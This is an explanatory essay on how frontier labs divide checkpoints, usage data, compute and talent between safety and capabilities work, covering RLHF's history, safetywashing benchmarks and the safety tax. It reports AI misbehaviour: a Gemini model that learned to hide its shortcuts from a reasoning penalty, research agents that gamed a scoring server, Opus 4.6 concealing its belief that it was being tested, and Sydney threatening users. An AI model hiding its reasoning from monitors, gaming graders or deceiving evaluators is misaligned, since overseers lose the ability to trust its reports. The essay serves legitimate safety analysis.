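Labs save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to find out when a behavior appeared. Suppose a lab has 17 checkpoints, and the first model never lies about its test results but the last one does. If the behavior persists once it appears, a researcher can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the range that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. Four tests place the change between two neighboring checkpoints, and the researcher can then examine what the lab was training on at the time. Copying a checkpoint takes nothing away from the capabilities team, although storing and testing it costs money. Outsiders can do the same with the few open models whose makers publish checkpoints, but they can't reconstruct a closed model's history from its final version.

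*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start of training to about 36.4% by the end.

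A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts increased as much as suspicious features did, it took 126 by the end and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved.

Google also had a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. The model talked about cheating at a roughly constant rate in that run, so the penalty was the likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

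Working at Google let staff discover the accident because they had the training records, knew what the penalty covered and had a similar run for comparison. An outsider with the finished model would have seen only that it rarely mentioned cheating. But the finding didn't depend on a frontier system, since the run was small and unrelated to any production model. A university group could deliberately impose the same penalty on an open-weight model and measure the effect.

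Outside researchers also study training more generally. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, an independent organization, wrote the paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Through such collaborations, outsiders may get some of the benefit of having colleagues at a lab without becoming employees.

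Outsiders can't change the training run that produces a lab's next product. They can train a copy of an open model as they like and publish the result in the hope that a lab will adopt it, but a safety researcher at the lab may be able to get a faulty reward corrected the same week. This influence is scarce in a way that weights and checkpoints aren't, because each production run has only one data mixture and one set of rewards. A change that makes the model more honest may delay the schedule or weaken something the product team wanted. Even with unlimited chips, the safety and product teams would still have to agree on what to reward.

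### Tools, usage data and colleagues

Experiment tools are the easiest of these inputs to share, and labs publish some of theirs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, the improved lenses, and a public demonstration on Qwen, an open model. Publishing other tools, such as a lab's systems for running reinforcement learning on thousands of chips, would reveal commercial methods, and these tools are of little use to someone without the chips.

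Usage data is harder to replace. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission once in a million tasks. A test with 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching even one case, whereas a company whose customers run ten million tasks should expect about ten. Staff use also produces evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions it had observed in its evaluations and internal use of Claude. Outsiders can collect conversations from volunteers or study the agents they run, but these samples are smaller and may differ from ordinary use. Safety staff can read the records without depriving the product team of them, but customers may lose some privacy, which gives a lab a reason to restrict access even among its own employees.

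Part of colleagues' expertise is knowing things that nobody wrote down. An engineer may remember, for instance, that a particular grader could see a model's reasoning. Outsiders have to infer such facts from published documents or ask someone who knows. Questions from outsiders and insiders alike take time that the engineer would otherwise spend on capabilities work.

Once researchers publish, though, their expertise spreads well beyond the company that paid for it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized evaluations influenced his team's change of direction. Anthropic did the work on its own model, but Google DeepMind could learn from it without access to Claude's weights.

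### Which results needed the newest model

Researchers need access to a particular model to establish how it behaves. They could not have established from an older system that Opus 4.6 sometimes concealed its belief that it was in a test, or that Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing down its reasoning. They also need the model itself to decide whether it is safe to release and to investigate what it did in an incident. Anthropic's 2023 argument holds up well for this kind of work, which makes up a good share of current safety work.

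Research on general mechanisms and methods depends less on access to frontier models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used only open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, although they did the work through a fellowship program at Anthropic. They asked whether single neurons, the computing units in a network, could help with safety work without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model through further training.

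Shone and Dunlap then tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, using public models that other groups had already trained to forget material on cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters to anyone who plans to release weights, and the research required no access to a closed model.

Counting publications may understate how often safety research needs the newest models. Labs may keep some findings about unreleased models private, and researchers on short fellowships may choose open models because it is easier to get permission to use them. Still, the evidence suggests a division of labor in which outsiders develop and test methods on open models, and people with inside access find out whether those methods work on the models that companies are about to deploy.

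Some outsiders may soon get access to the newest models too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have.

### Stronger models as safety researchers

Capabilities work can also help safety by producing models that carry out safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

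The usual score for this task is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

The best score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

*Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the experiment, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. Each agent had an isolated workspace, with access to a shared forum for exchanging ideas and a server that scored results. The agents cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent per hour.

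*Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the agents also cheated. One guessed the most common answers to mathematics problems, another probed the scoring server for the correct labels, and a third ran code to get its answers. As the title indicates, the gains didn't carry over to production. A method that does very well in one experimental setup may owe part of its success to features of that setup.

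People still chose the problem and gave the agents different starting points. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), once machines can propose good research directions, they will remove the only meaningful role people played in the work.

In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and privacy violations. Each agent took on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the results on several public benchmarks and tried again. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, because a model that refuses everything would score well on many safety tests.

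Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. For comparison, they gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods closed more of the gap than the researchers' methods did. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests that human guidance added little on problems like these.

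The study also checked for the kind of overfitting seen in April. The best methods reduced failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in automated multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the original tests. The comparison with people is less conclusive, because it pits the best results of a repeated automated search against what researchers could do in one working day.

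Outsiders can use this channel too. The code for the April experiment is public, and the August experiments needed little computing power per attempt. In November, Skye and Eam gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's open Gemma model that someone had altered to remove its refusals (*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, 2026). The agent worked for 12 hours on a server with one graphics chip, writing examples of good behavior and training Gemma on them. It could test its attempts repeatedly on 338 questions, and Skye and Eam reserved another 337 for its final version. The agent made the model safer, and the experiment didn't require a job at OpenAI or Google.

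A lab's safety staff get stronger models earlier and may be able to run many more copies, but the capabilities team gets the models just as early. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automated alignment work as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI that increasingly builds itself.

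Whether safety work can keep pace with capabilities work depends partly on which tasks can be scored reliably. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where human judges may miss an agent's errors. Much capabilities work has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. Stronger models may therefore speed up capabilities work and the more measurable parts of safety work well before they can be trusted with the hardest safety problems.

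## When safety research makes models more capable or easier to sell

In a frontier lab, safety work also spills over into capabilities work. A method that makes a model behave more as people want may make it a better product, and the revenue can pay for a stronger model. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT.

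### How human feedback went from safety project to product

RLHF began as an answer to a safety problem. Programmers can rarely write down a formula for good behavior, and a system that maximizes a bad formula may do things nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017), who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge behavior instead. A program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and a person watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a score r, and the scores implied a probability that the person would prefer clip A to clip B:

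P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the program uses reinforcement learning to get high scores, and people keep comparing clips of its new behavior. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

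In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers at the time thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. He wanted to get a basic version working so that he could go on to harder schemes such as debate. OpenAI colleagues started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models, and Christiano later took it over. When the method seemed nearly ready for production, some members of the team began building it into products, and their effort grew into a separate team. So for a while, the same group did the safety research and turned it into a product. An outside institute that published the same method could not also have supplied the staff who knew how to make it work.

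The product effort led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a model that continued text well but often ignored what a user had asked for, and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
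3. Reinforcement learning pushed the model toward answers with high predicted scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Without the penalty, a model tends to find odd answers that fool the reward model.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" because of the hundredfold saving in size. The small model was better at giving people what they had asked for, though it didn't know more than the large one, and this was a large part of what customers would pay for.

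Since both papers appeared, training on feedback has become a routine part of post-training. Other models now grade many of the answers, sometimes against written principles. Labs also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks to improve models' reasoning, which is capabilities work. Old weaknesses have persisted too. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

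### Was it good for safety?

Christiano defends the early work by arguing that it is hard to study how basic alignment methods fail before anyone has built them. More ambitious proposals also use the same ingredients, especially a reward learned from an expensive human overseer, and putting ideas into practice teaches people how to do it again. He thinks the harm was small because RLHF wasn't very important to revenue, since simple imitation of good answers works nearly as well, and because others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. His "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

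Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because no other lab focused on capabilities had built an RLHF system by then. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from the OpenAI group.

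Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to talk to, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. This could be partly checked, because OpenAI had released one model trained by imitating highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But one commenter on the post found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model, and another pointed out that OpenAI might have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

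Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided more evidence in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. This is a good argument, because a small gain in average quality can hide a large gain in how a model behaves when people provoke it, but it depends on Branwen's guess about Microsoft's methods.

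Habryka and Christiano's numerical estimates were closer than their opening statements suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went unusually directly into building such AI and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much larger effect on the race between companies. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply that RLHF sped up the arrival of human-level AI by at least four to eight weeks. He also worried about the number of companies in the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

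A commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. That is fair, but it means the benefits also came from a head start, and he conceded that the head start helped less than he had hoped. He had expected techniques such as debate to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF.

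*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* treats Christiano's defense as an example of the dangerous argument that work advancing capabilities matters little if someone else will soon do it. The essay holds that such work needs more than a plausible argument to justify it. On the evidence, RLHF probably did remove an obstacle to selling chatbots, and a competitor would probably have removed it before long. It is harder to say whether the early start helped safety, because the main benefit Christiano had planned for came late.

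### How much safety researchers speed up AI in general

In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposite view to Habryka. In an interview partly reproduced in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said that capabilities and alignment research are "almost the same thing" because progress on each had helped the other. Christiano objected in the comments on the transcript that what matters is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of ability. He argued that making weak systems smarter sooner doesn't help with that, because weak systems weren't going to kill anyone.

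But Christiano also thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that has side effects on capabilities. He estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about such side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that adding 10% more people to capabilities work might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's efforts and progress also depends on compute. Safety researchers would add less, since they aren't trying to advance capabilities. He called this a rough argument and said the facts of a particular case could outweigh it.

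One critic in the discussion gave the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team had developed. The critic thought it made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and drew billions of dollars into the field. Christiano replied that people should object to a lab deliberately generating hype, not to the research that made the product better. He thought Anthropic's quiet early use of Claude for research was a reasonable example to follow. Another commenter thought that many of the most valuable ideas for capabilities came from safety researchers. Christiano answered that the field overrates clever ideas compared with spending more on larger models. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by choosing to train GPT-3, which they knew would advance capabilities.

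The estimate of under 1% seems reasonable for a typical safety project. It is less reliable for safety research as a whole, because a few projects may account for most of the commercial effect, and no one can predict which ones from a headcount. It also excludes the role of safety-minded people in founding labs, which some critics consider the larger effect.

### Testing a method for side effects

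Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose checking individual methods for capabilities externalities, their term for unintended gains in general ability. A method that improves a safety measure without changing general ability clearly helps. One that raises both has an uncertain effect, because greater ability can reduce some dangers and increase others.

Under their test, a researcher measures how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and then how much it changes something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy in classifying images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a researcher who improved only accuracy would see the safety score rise too. Some methods, however, improve detection well beyond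 what a model's accuracy would predict, and only those make the model safer than it would have become by default.

By this standard, RLHF trained on people's preferences across general tasks does poorly, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a general ability, with honesty and calibration (stating the right degree of confidence). Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working directly on honesty and calibration.

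They also answer researchers who say that studying long-term problems requires advancing capabilities. Many neglected safety problems don't require this, they argue, and the rest of the field will supply stronger models anyway. This argument doesn't address how soon those models will arrive or who can use them, which is why Anthropic argued for working at the frontier.

Their preferred goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and for more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities gains almost entirely. In the comments on Altman's interview, Christiano proposed a different rule, which can be written as

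value = S − X·A

where S is the safety progress, A is the acceleration of AI, and X is how much harm a unit of acceleration does. Compare a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration with one that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. The first is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. A rule against any side effects would always choose the second. The critic's answer was that researchers who work under commercial pressure will tend to talk themselves into a low X, so a strict rule may produce better decisions even if it sometimes rejects good projects. That worry applies with particular force inside a lab, where a low estimate of X suits the employer.

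### What safety benchmarks measure

A second approach looks at the tests that researchers use to show progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far scores on safety benchmarks simply follow general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination alone accounted for 70.8% of the variation. If B is the table of rescaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is

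score(i) = (B · PC₁)(i)

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using training compute instead of the score for the 21 models whose compute they could obtain or estimate. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

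| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not flattering users | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
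| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Tricky or altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Tricky or altered text | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
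| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined had high correlations with general capabilities. They treat anything below 40% as low. Several of the benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary capabilities tests did, which had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They call it safetywashing when someone presents an ordinary capabilities gain as safety progress, whether on purpose or not. Their example is Google DeepMind's use of one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure,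 when that part has a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Its questions include enough context to have a right answer, and the benchmark's makers intended them only as a contrast to the ambiguous questions.

The comparison across companies is open to the same objection as comparisons of their growth. Labs that can afford more compute may also spend more on safety training, so more capable models could score better on safety benchmarks even if capability contributed nothing. But the correlations were similar in 27 base models, which hadn't yet had safety training. In those models, for instance, TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capabilities. Spending on safety training is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

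The figures describe models available in 2024 and may not hold for later ones. OpenAI found Astra more resistant to manipulation than its less capable predecessor, whereas among the earlier chat models, the more capable ones tended to be slightly less resistant. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same research team, warned of such changes. TruthfulQA scores had become more closely correlated with capability as models improved, and the team expected the same for sycophancy.

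### Two readings of a high correlation

A high correlation could be good news. If honesty, for example, really improves as models become more capable, capabilities researchers will improve it anyway. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should then spend their time on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

But a high correlation could also mean that the benchmark misses the property it was meant to measure. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize the morally acceptable answer. A more capable model will recognize it more often, but may still not act on it. The two benchmarks in the table that test moral conduct instead of moral knowledge had negative correlations. On this reading, a rising ETHICS score is almost no evidence of safety, and leaving the problem to capabilities researchers would be a serious mistake.

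The coefficient is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can test behavior in settings unlike the benchmark, or split a benchmark into parts. Ren and colleagues do the second with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration in which lower is better:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score's refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. If one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, and another does the same at 90%, both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The Brier score makes the second model look better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Among language models, rankings by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error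 alone.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. All these correlations concern the effect of general ability on safety scores, not how much a safety method adds to ability, which was the point in dispute over RLHF. To measure that, a researcher has to test a model's general ability before and after applying the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

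### The safety tax

Such before-and-after tests also measure the safety tax, the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to reach a given level of safety. For a single test, the tax on performance is

(score before − score after) / score before

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before safety training and 76% after, the tax is 5%. If it answers 84% after, the tax is −5%, because safety training improved its score on that test.

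Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative can depend on the test. Human raters strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, which is a negative tax, but Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They removed much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

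The effect of RLHF on capability also depends on model size. Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF made small models worse on a wide range of tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on language tests given without worked examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no change in ability, with the base model averaging 73.7% on a set of exams and the RLHF version 74.0%. But RLHF, though intended partly for safety, worsened one safety property, calibration, making GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. Ren and colleagues found the same side effect more widely, with calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

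Other methods have greater drawbacks. Among 63 image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered pictures, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between resistance and ordinary accuracy, so the more accurate classifiers tended to be easier to fool. Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safety Tax* that when models trained to reason at length before answering were then given safety training, they gave fewer harmful answers but became worse at reasoning. Safety measures may also have drawbacks when they leave the model unchanged, as with Anthropic's cybersecurity filters and OpenAI's monitoring.

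A lab needs no persuasion to adopt a safety method with a negative tax, because the method improves its product. That improvement also makes the method likely to speed up AI development. Methods with a positive tax are less likely to speed it up, but they depend on a company's willingness to give something up. A profit-seeking lab therefore has the least reason to fund the safety work that is least likely to speed up AI, unless customers or regulators reward it for the result.

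### Wider use and public reassurance

Customers often reward safety improvements. Christiano noted that unreliable AI, especially AI that confidently gives false answers, was a major obstacle to many uses. Fixing this can raise revenue even if the model scores no higher on any capability test. His critic accepted that safety has commercial value but thought its effect on the pace of AI was very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. Taken too far, the worry that safety work speeds up AI would also count against any public discussion of AI risk, which draws attention and investment to AI.

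Whether wider use is dangerous depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A company might release a model only if it believes the chance of a disaster is below 2%. Without safety work the chance is 5%, so the company holds the model back. If safety work lowers the chance to 1%, the company releases the model, and the public faces a 1% risk from it instead of none. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same work would have cut the public's risk from 5% to 1%. Safety work can also do harm by making a company underestimate a risk.

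Safety staff can reassure people outside the company too. When the interviewer asked Altman what had made OpenAI confident enough to release its products, he said that the company had tried to break its own systems and that outside auditors, red teams and safety organizations had examined them. These checks are worthwhile, and they also make a release easier to defend to customers and regulators.

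*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) gives four reasons not to join the labs at all. Safety researchers can't catch up with the growing complexity of models and the systems they connect to. Their methods help companies build products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to develop those abilities. Competition pushes labs toward commercial work, and managers can move safety staff onto it. Finally, looking serious about safety reassures people, which makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win over consumers.

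In later discussion, Ellen distinguished actual safety from perceived safety. Outsiders restrict a company only if they think its systems are dangerous. If safety teams make the systems seem much safer but do little to make them safe, they mainly protect the company from restrictions that would have done more to make them safe.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs at the labs, disagreed, saying that working at a lab, even in a role outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a careful person turns down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. On this view, the company will still advertise its safety work, only slightly less convincingly, and colleagues will hear fewer warnings. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as an individual one, and that if a whole community stopped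 recommending these jobs, the public would learn that people who care about safety no longer trust the labs.

The argument depends heavily on Ellen's first reason. If research can't make large general-purpose models safer, then even a little false reassurance outweighs its benefits. But Chen and colleagues reduced several kinds of misbehavior with methods that carried over to larger models, and Anthropic's audits found concealed beliefs that ordinary testing would have missed. These results suggest that the benefit is above zero, though they don't prove that research will keep pace with much stronger systems. The size of the reassurance effect is also uncertain. One participant in the later discussion doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one, in which case better research would add little to a company's reputation. The participant also pointed out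 that a team that monitors dangerous abilities well might alarm outsiders rather than reassure them, if the company lets it publish its findings.

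## Dividing one pool of compute

Safety and capabilities teams can share a lab's weights, checkpoints and training code, but they compete for its chips. How a frontier lab divides them therefore heavily affects whether capabilities work crowds out safety work.

### How labs hold their chips

In October 2026, before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that managers can move a chip from one use to another. The economist Gan (2026) quotes the phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and lists the uses as research, model development, serving customers and internal work. Software makes the pooling possible by assigning jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.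 The chips aren't perfectly interchangeable, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may end up with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs.

In the short run, the pool is nearly fixed in size. Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, and the commitments in the prospectus total $542 billion to $567 billion. Customers have usually wanted more than the company could supply, so few chips sit idle. A safety team that needs more chips this month will probably have to take them from someone else. Over several years, commercial success can pay for a bigger pool.

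Taking chips from customers is expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and had revenue of $11.6 billion. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If that proportion held in the second quarter, about $1.5 billion of compute brought in all of the revenue, or nearly $8 per dollar of compute. This is an average, and the next customer might well pay less. Still, a manager who moves chips from customers to safety work can estimate the revenue the company gives up, but can't put a dollar value on the harm it may avoid.

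The same accounts imply that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. These uses include free users and the company's own use of Claude, as well as research and model development. Because customers were waiting for capacity, Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of compute for research more than the revenue from selling it. If so, a safety team probably competes for chips mainly with capabilities research rather than with customers.

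OpenAI seems to divide its pool more evenly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the company split its compute about equally between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments instead of final training runs. Experiments are easier to postpone than final training runs, so a lab running many of them has some room for safety work if its managers want to do it.

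Who owns the chips affects who decides how they are divided. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute a developer uses, whether owned or rented. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, which also serve cloud customers and other Google products, and outsiders can't see exactly how much compute it gets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. A DeepMind safety team's compute depends both on how much Google gives the lab and on how the lab divides it.

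### What labs disclose about safety's share

No frontier lab publishes a regular, independently checked account of how much of its compute goes to safety work. Labs have made promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to alignment, but these don't show how much compute the work actually received.

The closest thing to a record of how a lab divides its compute is an estimate that Anthropic published in September 2026 as part of a proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20. Its share of the company's total compute would be smaller. If research and development used 70% of the total, for example, safety work would have used 4.2%.

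The estimate also relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and a large training run in another week could change the proportions a lot. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. That is reasonable, since a researcher who reads transcripts all day may need few chips. But the share also doesn't show whether safety staff got the compute they asked for. A better measure of crowding out would be how long their experiments waited for chips compared with those of capabilities staff.

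The choice of categories can also change the safety share a lab reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Capabilities research takes 64% of its compute, other research 4%, and safeguard classifiers, which screen requests and answers for danger, another 4%. The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 8% if it counted the classifiers as safety work, or 4% if it counted them as part of serving customers.

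A small share of a fast-growing pool can be a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Six percent of the later pool is roughly equal to the entire earlier pool. Whether a constant share is enough depends on how much harder it gets to make models safe as they become more capable.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

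Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model that addresses this. Several developers compete to build a new technology, and each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Two production functions turn the compute into results:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

In the first, X_p is the compute a developer uses for performance, and p is the resulting performance. B is the productivity of that compute, and β is how strongly performance responds to more compute. If β is 1/2, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance.

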